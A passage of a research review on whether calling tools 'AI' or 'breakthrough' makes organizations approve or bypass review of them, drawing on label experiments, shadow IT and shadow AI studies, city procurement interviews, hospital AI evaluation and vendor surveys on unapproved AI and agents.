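| Paquin and colleagues | Physicians, 2019–2020 | Early promising results, may be substantially better than existing treatments | 59% |

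Paquin and colleagues note that physicians with no preference for the label should have split about evenly. By that standard, the label changed the choice of about nine physicians in a hundred, not 42 or 44. Some of the drop from 94% to 59% may reflect what physicians had learned about the designation since 2016, because the share who knew that it requires only preliminary evidence had risen from 45% to 65%. But the pharmacists answered only months before these physicians, knew about as much, and chose the labelled drug almost 90% of the time when the description of the alternative included bad news. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the wording of the alternative.

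Specialist experience made little difference. More than half of the oncologists said they were familiar with the designation, compared with 17% of primary care physicians. But 63% of the oncologists and 59% of the primary care physicians chose the breakthrough drug, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

The same flaw could affect a purchasing decision. If a manufacturer compares a "frontier agent" with ordinary invoice software, and the seller leaves out the agent's limitations while the software's are listed in full, the agent has an advantage that doesn't come from the word "frontier".

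### An "AI" label on the same system

"Breakthrough" is only praise, but "AI" also names a kind of technology that people already have opinions about. Several experiments have tested the effect of the "AI" label by telling participants that an AI is helping them when there is no AI, much like giving patients a placebo.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants solved word puzzles online. Some were told that a novel AI-based system would analyse their webcam image and choose puzzles of suitable difficulty, while others expected no such help. The description raised expectations, and in a second experiment participants also rated their own performance more highly. Error rates did not differ significantly.

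In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to lower expectations as well as raise them. Their 64 participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen, once with a supposed AI system switched on and once with it off. The researchers told half of them that the system was "cutting-edge", reliable and safe, and had improved earlier users' performance. They told the other half that it was new, untested and risky, and had worsened earlier users' performance.

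Both groups expected the AI to help. On average, participants estimated their score at 142 out of 200 with the system on and 130 with it off, and the description made no detectable difference. They performed very slightly better when they thought the system was on, reacting about seven milliseconds faster. However, only 27 of the 64 said afterwards that they had fully believed in the system.

One explanation is that people don't read warnings. Kloft and colleagues therefore gave the negative description to 90 more people online, and required 46 of them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The 44 who could continue regardless expected about 20 more correct answers out of 200 with the AI than without it. The 46 who had to answer correctly expected only about three more, although they still thought the AI would make them faster.

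This is one of the more practical findings in the literature, since a reviewer can also skim a supplier's list of known weaknesses. The researchers described the system as both untested and harmful, so the result does not isolate the effect of novelty. If anything, it suggests that calling a system "new and untested" does little to deter people once they have heard "AI".

In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), an AI label on a computer mouse made participants expect better performance. After they used the mouse, neither their measured performance nor their own ratings of it were better. The researchers suggest that people's familiarity with mice may have kept the label from affecting their judgment after use.

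A trial of a payments agent would correct some expectations in the same way. Staff would soon notice if it matched invoices badly, but they would not notice that it could read the whole company's email, because the excess access would not change how it performed in the trial.

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) measured both how well people expected a system to work and how much they would trust it with a decision. (The lead researcher is Markus Langer, not the psychologist Ellen Langer.) In the first experiment, 397 people, mostly in the United Kingdom, rated one of ten terms for the same general kind of system. They thought "artificial intelligence" sounded more capable than "automated system", "algorithm", "decision support system" or "sophisticated statistical model". But when they were asked how well the system would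 do 13 specific tasks compared with a human, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, the term made no significant difference.

In the second experiment, 533 people read about a system that made a decision on its own, and another 89 read about a human manager. The decision was either to assign maintenance work in a factory or to evaluate a customer service employee from recorded calls. Participants generally trusted the system more, and thought it fairer, when it was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". This applies most clearly to evaluating employees, the baseline task in the analysis. For assigning maintenance work, "sophisticated statistical model" got the lowest ratings of all the terms. The effect of a term depends on the task, so there is no reason to expect one term to make every agent look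 safer.

Marketing research has found a similar reluctance. Dogan Gursoy, who worked on a set of consumer experiments, told Fortune (2024) that in every case, people were less willing to buy a product when its description mentioned "AI" instead of "high tech". The effect was stronger for products that people considered risky. The experiments show that a fashionable term can put people off, but they do not compare novelty with its absence, because both wordings suggest something modern.

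The word "agent" may also change judgment, at least when the judge is a language model. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), researchers asked language models how much they would trust different sources of advice. The models said they would trust an "LLM agent" less than an "algorithm", and an "expert algorithm" more. The models included Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are both several generations old. Their answers are also weak evidence about human reviewers.

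### When novelty counts against an idea

Other experiments have found that people penalize novelty itself. In *The Bias Against Creativity* (2012), Jennifer Mueller, Shimul Melwani and Jack Goncalo argued that people who say they want creative ideas often reject them because new ideas are uncertain. In one experiment, they made some participants feel uncertain by telling them they might receive extra money through a lottery. This group still said they valued creativity, but a reaction-time test suggested that they associated creativity with unpleasant things more than they did practicality.

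In another experiment, participants wrote in support of either the view that every problem has only one correct solution or the view that it has more than one. Arguing for a single solution was meant to make people less tolerant of uncertainty. Participants then rated an idea for a running shoe that used nanotechnology to adjust the thickness of its fabric, cool the foot and prevent blisters. Those with a stronger hidden bias against creativity, as measured by reaction-time tests, thought the shoe was less creative. Such tests are a disputed way to measure attitudes, and nobody had to decide whether to fund the shoe, so the experiments are better evidence for a possible mechanism than for how a purchasing committee behaves.

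In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl studied something closer to organizational review, a real grant competition that they ran at a leading research university. They randomly assigned 142 expert evaluators to 150 medical research proposals. Each evaluator scored 15 proposals, for a total of 2,130 scores. The researchers measured novelty by checking whether a proposal combined topics that earlier publications had not combined.

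Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. Random assignment kept evaluators from choosing proposals they liked, but it did not make the proposals equally good, so some of the most novel ones may have deserved their low scores. Even so, this is the strongest evidence here that novelty can make expert reviewers stricter, because the evaluators were doing their actual job with money at stake.

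### What could reconcile the results

None of these experiments tested procurement or security reviewers. Applying their results to the payments agent requires working out which participants are most like the people who would review it, and why the participants disagreed.

The results differ partly because the two sets of researchers varied different things. In the drug trial, everyone read about a familiar kind of benefit, and some people also read a flattering word. The grant evaluators saw no flattering word and had to judge whether an unfamiliar combination of ideas would work. An AI agent can come with both a flattering label and an unfamiliar design. "Frontier" might raise the accounts manager's estimate of how many invoices the agent will process, while an unfamiliar way of connecting to the payment system might make the security analyst uneasy. This does not explain Gursoy's results,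 in which a word alone put people off familiar products, so the reputation of the particular word must matter too. None of these studies tested "frontier" or "transformative".

The results for physicians and pharmacists suggest that labels sway experts as well as consumers, although the clean test by Paquin and colleagues found a much smaller effect than the well-known figures indicate. Some evidence points the other way. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier research in which experts were often more reluctant than other people to rely on algorithms.

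How much a label sways experts may depend more on how much material they have than on their expertise. Physicians choosing between two drugs had one line about each, so the label was a large part of what they knew. The grant evaluators had whole proposals and could look for weaknesses. A security analyst with an audit report, a penetration test and a list of permissions is much like the grant evaluators, while a vice-president who approves a waiver based on a one-page summary is closer to the physicians. If this is right, the label would influence waivers more than the security assessment, unless the supplier persuades the analyst to accept a demonstration in place of the usual evidence.

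These experiments provide little support for personal accountability as an explanation, though it is plausible. People who choose an imaginary drug in an online survey lose nothing if they are wrong, which might make them more receptive to a label. But the grant evaluators would not have had to pay for a failed project either, and they still gave novel proposals lower scores. Inside a company, accountability could make people more or less receptive to novelty, since an analyst risks blame and an executive may gain credit.

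The most convincing explanation is that people were answering different questions. Labels raised expectations of how well a drug or an AI system would work. But when Langer and colleagues asked about trust and fairness, people rated "artificial intelligence" lower than some plainer names, even though they thought it sounded more capable. Staw and Epstein found a similar split in company records, where association with popular management techniques improved ratings of a company's innovativeness but not of its financial soundness.

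A reviewer deciding whether the payments agent is impressive is therefore more likely to be influenced by its label than one deciding whether it should be able to change a supplier's bank details. The danger is that how impressive the agent seems will affect the decision about what it is allowed to do. Kloft and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people with high expectations of a sham AI system took more risks in their own decisions. Those participants were using the system, not reviewing it, but a manager who expects large savings may accept a security weakness for much the same reason.

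## Field studies of shadow IT, city purchasing and hospital AI

Researchers have to study workplaces to learn why employees connect a tool without asking, because experiments on reviewers can't detect cases that never reach review. They have done this for about two decades under the heading of shadow IT. Hardly any of them set out to study novelty, but their work is still a good test of the rival explanations, such as slow approval and easy access.

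### Why employees go around the IT department

*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviews 107 academic papers published between 2000 and August 2018. It sorts the causes mentioned in those papers and counts how many papers mention each. The table's last column adds an invented example from the manufacturer that wants a payments agent.

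| Cause | Share of papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IT department and business staff out of step, so needs go unmet | 41% | IT has never heard about the 600 invoices that pile up each month |
| Shortcomings of official systems | 41% | The accounting software can't read scanned invoices |
| Personal motivation and colleagues' behaviour | 30% | Someone in purchasing already uses an agent and goes home on time |
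| Technology that is easy to get | 21% | Signing up takes ten minutes |
| Slow IT department | 21% | A request for invoice software waits behind 40 others |
| Lower expected cost | 19% | The agent costs $50 a month and an upgrade costs $200,000 |
| No rule against it | 12% | The policy covers installed software but not online services |

These percentages are shares of papers, not of employees. Unmet needs appear in about 44 of the 107 papers (41%), but that doesn't mean they cause 41% of shadow IT. The evidence is also mostly qualitative. Klotz and colleagues classify 45 of the papers as case or interview studies, 11 as survey research and only five as experiments.

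The reviewers do not list novelty as a cause, though they use the word in classifying shadow IT, to separate unofficial technology from misused official technology. The nearest category is motivation and colleagues' behaviour, which includes employees who expect a reward or better performance from a tool. Copying a colleague is a small-scale bandwagon effect. Some papers may have described excitement about new technology, which the reviewers then filed under motivation.

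Researchers may also have missed novelty because few were looking for it. *Shadow IT and Business-Managed IT*, another review of 107 papers, found that 55 used no established theory and the other 52 used 37 different theories. A researcher who collects reasons without a theory to test will mostly hear the reasons that employees find easy to give. An accounts manager, for example, is much more likely to say that the old software is slow than that a sales video made the approval form seem out of date.

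Raković, Sakal and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow IT*, reviewed 77 papers and came to similar conclusions. Employees build or buy their own tools because the company's main business system is inflexible or unreliable, IT takes too long to respond, and the alternative looks cheap at first. The two reviews cover much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Raković and colleagues also report, from earlier research, that shadow systems usually have some local approval that conflicts with official IT policy. The accounts manager may therefore have a boss's approval and sincerely believe that the agent is allowed.

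Klotz and colleagues cite a study in which people who used an unofficial system found the official one just as useful as nonusers did, so dissatisfaction with the official system can't have been the whole reason. In another study they cite, 80% of the employees who violated IT standards did not know they were violating them. Novelty framing could explain few of those violations, because people who don't know a rule exists can't decide that AI is too new for it, though the framing could perhaps make them less inclined to look for a rule.

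### Unapproved AI at Australian infrastructure companies

Recent studies of shadow AI mostly describe the same motives. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which presents a tool for finding unapproved agents on company computers, quotes a definition by Silic and colleagues that calls shadow AI a "sociotechnical governance failure". On this view, employees' disobedience results from problems in how an organization supplies and controls technology.

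Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed 32 executives and managers at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organizations between December 2025 and April 2026. Only one organization reported no shadow AI, and it had blocked unapproved tools early. Participants at the others said staff wanted to save time on drafting and summarizing, and could open a public chatbot on any phone. Official alternatives arrived slowly, partly because some organizations set budgets in four- or five-year cycles and partly because of old infrastructure, including databases that one organization had set up in the 1980s.

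One of the causes comes close to novelty framing. Several participants described workplaces where executives were so enthusiastic about AI that staff felt free to experiment before any rules existed, although nobody had announced an exemption. This is plausible, but the evidence is managers' interpretations of their employees' behaviour. The researchers did not interview those employees or compare enthusiasm for AI with enthusiasm for an older technology.

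The same organizations were cautious about adopting AI officially, which Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues attribute to strict regulation of essential services. So strict review and widespread bypass can coexist. The interviews don't establish how much novelty contributed to either, and some causes of delay, such as a five-year budget cycle, affect purchases of equipment like pumps as well as AI.

Many of these organizations had introduced Microsoft Copilot as an approved substitute, which should reduce shadow AI if unmet needs are the cause. Participants thought it had reduced the risk, but informal use continued, particularly where staff thought the approved tool lacked something. One participant blamed inertia, since people were already using ChatGPT by the time the organization had a policy. Many people probably started using unapproved tools to meet a need, then continued partly out of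 habit.

Some AI also entered these organizations without any employee choosing it. Suppliers switched on AI features in software that had already passed review, sometimes mentioning them only in small print. Curious staff tried the features, and the security team had to assess them after they were already in use. The change to the product after approval is enough to explain this kind of gap, without price or enthusiasm playing a part.

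These findings apply only loosely to AI agents. Participants reported no unapproved agents, and the AI use they knew about was people chatting with a model. A chatbot has access only to what an employee gives it, whereas the agent in the payments example has continuing access to a mailbox and a payment system. The managers could also have missed unapproved agents. One said that staff had built their own AI systems for searching documents, and that management heard about them only when the builders wanted to share them. Administrators at some organizations could install whatever they liked, and they are best placed to set up an agent without anyone noticing.

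### Curiosity among Swedish physicians

The clearest evidence that novelty attracts people to unapproved AI comes from medicine. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers that 357 physicians gave in December 2023 and January 2024. The physicians mainly used ChatGPT, through personal accounts and on their own devices. ChatGPT had no certification as a medical device, which EU law requires for software intended for diagnosis or treatment.

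The researchers grouped the physicians' purposes into four categories:

- **Clinical work:** getting a second opinion on a diagnosis, especially for rare conditions or puzzling symptoms.
- **Administration:** turning a complicated radiology report into a letter that a patient can understand, for example.
- **Research and professional development:** keeping up with new findings in their field.
- **Technological interest and curiosity:** trying out AI for its own sake, which for some physicians meant programming their own tools.

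Some physicians in the last category said that AI was the future of medicine and that they should be involved from the start. They may have wanted to be at the forefront, much like Abrahamson's managers, who adopted techniques to appear progressive, although the physicians were writing anonymously and had nobody to impress. Other physicians in the survey wanted AI's abilities evaluated before hospitals officially adopted it.

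A physician might try ChatGPT out of curiosity and never think about device certification, which is different from believing that the rules don't apply to a new tool. The answers couldn't separate these motives because the questionnaire's questions were about how AI had changed the physicians' work and what had influenced their decision to use it, not about unapproved use. The researchers noticed that the tools were unapproved only while reading the answers, and then restarted their analysis.

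The researchers also included only physicians who already used AI, and chose not to count how often each purpose came up. The study therefore can't show whether curiosity motivated five physicians or 150, or how many others were just as curious but waited for approval.

In *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, a commentary on the study, Rader and Brownstein (2026) point out that clinicians have done this before. They photographed wounds with their own smartphones and sent the pictures by messaging app before hospitals had a secure way to share images. That history favours the older explanation, in which people with a job to do use whatever tools they have at hand. Rader and Brownstein want hospitals to evaluate tools faster, but they doubt speed alone would be enough, because even well-resourced hospitals can't keep up with new tools. They also want hospitals to be open with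 patients and staff about which tools they use.

### How a city buys AI

Shadow IT research focuses on employees who avoid review, but an organization's own rules can also let a tool bypass it. The best field evidence of this comes from local government. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in IT or innovation departments, and the rest included purchasing specialists and a director of procurement. The researchers defined AI broadly, so the interviews covered gunshot detectors and licence plate readers as well as chatbots. The researchers also read the cities' purchasing handbooks and AI policies, which let them check some of what the employees said.

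Cities tended to follow six steps when they bought something through open competition. The city typically publishes a request for proposals describing what it needs, and suppliers send in detailed bids. Liz, a purchasing specialist (all names are pseudonyms), showed the researchers how ten colleagues had each scored the bids for an earlier IT purchase from 1 to 15 on several criteria, such as the quality of the project plan. The group then met to compare scores and invited the top three suppliers to give a demonstration. After choosing a winner, the city negotiates a contract that can cover data security, data ownership and who pays if someone sues. In some cities, the council also has to approve the contract.

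At each stage, someone can challenge the payments agent. Liz's colleagues could give it a low score, a lawyer could insist on a contract term about who pays for a fraudulent transfer, and a council member could ask in public why the agent needs access to so much email. But much of the AI in the study never went through this process, because cities have several legitimate ways to buy or accept things without it.

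| Route | Open competition | Contract negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Full request for proposals | Yes | Yes |
| Free tool | No | No, the city accepts the supplier's terms |
| Purchase below a cost threshold, often with a city payment card | No | No, the city accepts the supplier's terms |
| Donation from a company, foundation or university | No | Depends on the city |
| "Piggyback" on another government's contract with the supplier | No new competition | Often none |

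Cost thresholds explain a large part of the problem. Olivia, the procurement director, said that cities use them to sort purchases by risk, on the assumption that the most expensive projects are the riskiest. That assumption is sensible for office furniture but works badly for AI, because a free tool can still receive residents' personal data. One city in the study ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5. An employee in another city used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent and could have passed confidential government business to the supplier.

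The payments agent would probably avoid review in the same way. In one of the cities, purchases below a threshold in the tens of thousands of dollars received little central oversight. An agent that costs $200 a month comes to $2,400 a year, so a department there could buy it by card and connect it to the supplier mailbox without breaking any purchasing rule.

Donations show that the gap is older than the current excitement about AI. Johnson and colleagues mention that Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology for free. Cities have also long saved effort through piggyback contracts, which reuse terms another city has already agreed. The second city gets whatever protections the first negotiated, so if the first contract has no terms about AI, the second often has none either.

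### Two cities with different rules

Adrian is an IT director in a large city where departments such as the police and the public schools have traditionally run their own affairs. These departments don't have to consult IT before buying technology, and Adrian's department often learns of purchases below the threshold only afterwards, if at all.

Mari, a senior IT manager in another large city, said that anything involving a company goes through central review there, and even a gift needs a contract and a written description of the work. A police department there would need this paperwork before anyone could use free software, which a department in Adrian's city might never have to mention to IT.

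This contrast is the best evidence in the study that rules matter more than novelty. Suppliers presumably make similar claims about AI to both cities. If those claims were what got tools past reviewers, Mari's city should have a similar gap, but it closed the gap with a general rule that isn't about AI. The two cities surely differ in other ways too, and two interviews are not a controlled comparison, but the interviews do show that cities in the same market can have different arrangements.

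The interviewers also asked each employee to describe a typical AI purchase and explain how it differed from an ordinary technology purchase, which gave employees a chance to mention any special treatment. Employees repeatedly answered that AI has to go through all the existing processes. This is some evidence against the idea that cities review AI less strictly because it's new, but it isn't decisive, because an employee who had done so might not realize it or might not want to tell a researcher.

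Even if price and purchasing rules determine which tools escape review, novelty framing may still affect how many do. An excited department head will try more free tools than a bored one, and all of them fall below the purchasing threshold for review. Johnson and colleagues did not try to measure this effect, and could not have done so with 19 interviews.

The researchers' conclusion that cities acquire most AI outside formal competition is probably right but unproven. They reached cities through professional contacts, and large cities are overrepresented. More importantly, the employees they interviewed often couldn't see the purchases. One employee said their city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues in the same city said it had. Interviews can explain how a purchase gets past reviewers, but counting such purchases would require going through card statements and network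 logs.

### When a city does review AI

Some of the reviews that did take place were superficial, usually because the reviewers didn't know what to ask. One purchasing specialist said that she didn't really know what the risks of AI were and so could not protect the city from them. A team buying a chatbot never discussed with the supplier the possibility that the chatbot might give residents false information. Even cities that asked for technical details struggled to use them. Jennifer, a privacy manager, could ask a supplier for its accuracy figures but had no way to tell whether they were good.

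This review was lenient, but lack of expertise explains that at least as well as novelty framing does. The standard software checks covered security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems, on the assumption that software does what its programmers intended. Reviewers who relied on these checks missed problems because they treated AI as ordinary software, which is nearly the opposite of the mistake novelty framing would cause.

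According to Johnson and colleagues, suppliers' demonstrations shaped how cities thought about the benefits and dangers of AI, and employees in smaller cities felt overwhelmed by the hype. This is the closest the study comes to showing that framing affects a review. But the effect of framing is hard to separate from that of inexperience, because a reviewer who knows little about AI has to rely on the salesperson for facts.

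A bigger obstacle was that suppliers often refused to answer questions, saying that basic information about their systems was proprietary. When a supplier said this about a model's performance, Rebecca, who runs data and analytics for a medium-sized city, turned the purchase down. She could do so because her city council had adopted a policy requiring AI review. In other cities, the employees who reviewed AI had no authority to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards. A reviewer's formal power seems to have mattered more here than anything the supplier said about the future.

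In some cities, AI also received more scrutiny than other software. Three of the seven had set up a separate AI review, in which IT specialists assess a tool's risks and can ask the supplier for changes. Based on this assessment, some required public reporting or regular monitoring for high-risk systems and approved low-risk ones quickly. Cities also added AI questions to their requests for proposals, often borrowing them from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments that shares templates.

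These reviews can cover free and inexpensive tools that the purchasing department would never see, but they depend on someone noticing that a tool contains AI and asking for a review. Hana, an IT analyst, was fairly confident that her city would catch AI systems because every purchase there goes through one online system, but few of the other cities were that centralized. An extra review for anything called "AI" might encourage sellers to call their products something else, though none of the employees reported this.

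Several cities also had the problem that the Australian managers described, in which a supplier adds AI to software that the customer already uses. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. That is harder with software a city can't do without, and several employees said they had struggled to turn off new AI features in such products. No purchase takes place when a feature arrives this way, so neither a threshold nor a request for proposals gives anyone a reason to look at it. (How cities might redesign these triggers is a matter for the discussion of safeguards.)

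### Do hospitals test the AI they use?

Hospital surveys can show how common local evaluation is, which 19 interviews can't. In local evaluation, a hospital tests an AI model on data from its own patients. A model that predicts complications well in one hospital may do worse in another with older or poorer patients. The manufacturer would be doing the same kind of check if it tested the payments agent on its own invoices instead of relying on the seller's examples.

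Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models*, found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive AI models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of getting worse or returning to hospital. Among those hospitals, 61% had evaluated the models locally for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the summary quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. The data come from a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

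*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) gives newer figures from the association's 2024 survey. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, 66% had tested most or all of their models locally for accuracy and 53% for bias, and 53% monitored most or all of them after putting them into use. A third of the hospitals did none of these three checks for most of their models. Testing seems to have become more common, although the two papers may have counted hospitals differently. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and nobody inspected the tests.

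Novelty is a poor explanation for the missing tests, because hospitals have had predictive tools in some form for decades and many still don't check them properly. Money and expertise are better explanations. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works, reports that better-funded hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to evaluate them. Convenience may also matter. Of the hospitals with predictive models, 79% used ones from their electronic health record supplier, and a hospital that already trusts this company with its patient records may see little need to check its models.

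Generative AI is newer, so its arrival offers a rough test of whether careful hospitals drop their standards for something exciting. Everson and colleagues asked in 2024 whether hospitals used generative AI within their health record system or planned to do so within a year. Overall, 31.5% already used it and 24.7% planned to. The figures differed according to how consistently a hospital checked its predictive AI:

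| Checks done for most or all predictive models | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 28% | 19% |
| One | 61% | 18% |
| Two | 55% | 21% |
| All three | 40% | 40% |

Hospitals that did all three checks were more likely to adopt generative AI, or plan to, than hospitals that did none, but many more of them were still at the planning stage. The pattern was similar after the researchers adjusted for differences such as size, ownership and record system. This is consistent with careful hospitals taking longer over a new technology. More than a quarter of the hospitals that did not consistently do any of the checks were already using generative AI, and Everson and colleagues warn that some hospitals adopt these tools "without complete safeguards".

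Other explanations are possible. Only 6.5% of for-profit hospitals used generative AI in 2024, while 51% planned to within a year. This looks more like a few large chains preparing to introduce it everywhere than hundreds of hospitals each deciding to be careful. The adjustment for ownership should remove some of this effect, but probably not all. The survey did not ask why hospitals were waiting.

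Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. They describe this as more than double the 2024 rate and far above what hospitals had planned. However, the 2025 figure includes tools separate from the health record system, which the 2024 question did not cover. The share of hospitals using generative AI within the record system rose from 31.5% to 61%, close to the 56% expected if every hospital had kept to its plan. On this measure, hospitals adopted generative AI quickly but roughly on schedule.

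The strongest predictors of generative AI adoption in 2025 were membership of a multi-hospital system and use of Epic, the leading health record software. Hospitals with Epic were about 20 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than otherwise similar hospitals with other software. That supports the explanation that hospitals adopt AI more easily when it comes with a system their staff already use. But this can't be the only way hospitals get AI, because 85% of those with generative AI got at least some of it from third-party developers.

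## Surveys of employees and security teams

Most estimates of how often AI tools go unreviewed come from surveys, and companies that sell security products produce most of the figures. Marketers and journalists frequently cite these figures as evidence that companies have stopped checking what they deploy, but figures that sound alike often measure different things.

### How many employees use unapproved AI

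Cybernews, a cybersecurity news site, surveyed 1,003 employed American adults in August 2025, according to MarketingProfs. It found that 59% said they did work with AI tools that their employer had not approved, including 93% of executives and senior managers. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 57% of the people who used unapproved tools said that their manager knew and approved. That is about a third of everyone surveyed (57% of 59%).

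If the head of accounts lets staff paste invoices into a chatbot that the security team hasn't reviewed, this is still a bypass, because a manager's approval doesn't replace a review. But the staff may not think they are avoiding anything. Only 10% of Cybernews's respondents said their employer strictly prohibited unapproved AI, while 23% said it had no policy, 16% didn't know whether it had one and 16% said it actively encouraged such use. A year later, SurveyMonkey (2026) and the broadcaster CNBC found that most companies still had no official AI policy. An unapproved tool may often be one that nobody at the company has ever considered.

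The 59% is also hard to reconcile with larger or better-sampled surveys of overall AI use, because the share of workers using unapproved AI can't be larger than the share using any AI. Gallup surveyed more than 22,000 US workers in fall 2025, and nearly half said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In March 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,021 Americans from a panel that Ipsos recruits by home address, which gives a more representative sample than letting people sign themselves up. Half of the employed people who used AI used it for work, so at most half of all workers did. Cybernews probably either reached unusually keen users or had respondents who counted things like grammar checkers that other people don't think of as AI.

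*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers. KPMG, which sells advice on AI, helped to fund the study, but researchers at the University of Melbourne conducted it independently. They asked employees who used AI how often they had taken particular actions at work, and avoided the word "unapproved". Of these employees, 56% had at some point used AI without knowing whether they were allowed to, and 44% had used it in ways that contravened policies or guidelines. The 44% includes 13% who had done so only rarely.

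KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) later presented the 44% as a sign of "significant prevalence of shadow AI". That overstates the finding, because employees can also break a policy while using an approved tool, for example by pasting in customer data that the policy prohibits. The study also found that 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools, but their employers may well allow those tools.

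In the same study, 27% of employees never intentionally used AI at work, and 14% of those gave lack of approval as a reason. That is about 4% of all employees, so lack of approval kept relatively few people from using AI at all.

Gillespie and colleagues also found that conduct such as uploading sensitive information was most common where employers had banned generative AI. In those organizations 67% of AI users reported it, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The researchers suggest that bans may not work, but organizations may instead have banned AI after catching people misusing it. Employees without a policy also have none to report breaking, which may partly explain the 33% figure. Only 6% of employees reported a ban.

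### Why the estimates differ so much

Lenovo, which sells computers and managed security services, surveyed 6,000 full-time employees at organizations with at least 1,000 staff in December 2025 and January 2026. It titled the announcement of the results *70% of Enterprise AI is Uncontrolled*. The survey found that more than 70% of employees used AI every week and that up to a third used it without the IT department's oversight. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* gives the range as one-fifth to one-third. The 70% in Lenovo's title seems to be the share of employees who use AI weekly, not the share of AI that is uncontrolled.

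Lenovo's respondents were also unusual. Only 1% said they never used AI for work, compared with 27% in the Melbourne study a year earlier. AI use grew during that year, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Some researchers exclude non-users on purpose, so their percentages don't describe the whole workforce. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?*, for example, surveyed only office workers who were already familiar with AI tools.

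Other estimates range from about a quarter to almost everyone. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) reports relatively low figures from Thomson Reuters' survey of professionals. LexisNexis, a legal information company, and Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* each report a higher figure. The highest comes from ManageEngine, which sells IT management software.

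| Survey | Behaviour reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lenovo, large employers in 12 countries | Using AI outside the IT department's oversight | 20–33% |
| Thomson Reuters, professionals | Using AI tools the organization has not sanctioned | 34% (27% in government) |
| LexisNexis, professionals | Using generative AI without formal approval | 53% |
| Cybernews, US workers | Using AI tools the employer has not approved | 59% |
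| Microsoft, UK employees | Using unapproved consumer AI at work, ever | 71% |
| Microsoft, UK employees | Using unapproved consumer AI at work, every week | 51% |
| ManageEngine, working professionals | Putting information into an AI tool without approval | 93% |

The two Microsoft figures come from the same employees, so the 20-point gap between them is due entirely to how often someone has to use unapproved AI to be counted. Under ManageEngine's question, a person who once asked a chatbot to shorten an email could count. These surveys support the claim that unapproved AI use is common, probably involving at least a quarter of office workers, but they can't support a precise figure.

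### Executives who use unapproved AI

Several surveys suggest that executives avoid review more often than their staff do. This might be expected, since earlier evidence from company records showed that executives can gain from a fashionable technology before anyone knows whether it works. In addition to Cybernews's 93% figure, Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* reports a survey by the IT company TrustedTech in which 65% of decision-makers used unapproved AI, compared with 31% of employees below that level.

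The direction of this gap is more convincing than its size. If one in ten of Cybernews's respondents was an executive or senior manager, the 93% comes from only about 100 people. Executives may also use more AI of every kind, so a fair comparison may need to include only people who use AI. It is also unclear what "unapproved" means to someone who can approve tools. A finance director who tries a chatbot may consider it approved because they decided to try it.

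UpGuard, a company that monitors cyber risks, found that security leaders were more likely than others to report using unapproved tools, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shadow AI is widespread and executives use it the most* (2025). These leaders may trust their own judgment about which tools are safe, or they may be more honest about what counts as unapproved. Ignorance of the rules is an unlikely explanation, since they help to write them.

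### What security teams report about agents

Survey companies have mostly asked executives and security staff, rather than ordinary employees, about agents. The most quoted figure, 14.4% with full security and IT approval, comes from Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents.

Published accounts disagree about what the 14.4% measures. Shadow AI Watch, a website about unapproved AI, takes it as the share of agents that went live with full approval. Dumbris (2026), in *85.6% of Your Deployed Agents Don't Have Full IT Approval*, first reads it the same way, then explains that it is the share of organizations whose entire fleet of agents has full approval. If every company had 37 agents, roughly the average Gravitee reported, and each agent had a 95% chance of full approval, about 15% of companies would have full approval for all their agents (0.95^37). The second reading is therefore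 consistent with only one agent in 20 lacking full approval, while the first means that about six in seven lacked it.

It is also unclear who was surveyed for the 14.4% figure. The research firm Opinion Matters surveyed 750 technology executives for Gravitee in December 2025, 500 in the US and 250 in the UK. News reports often attribute the 14.4% to these executives, but Shadow AI Watch describes the executive survey as separate and attributes the figures reported alongside the 14.4% to technical teams.

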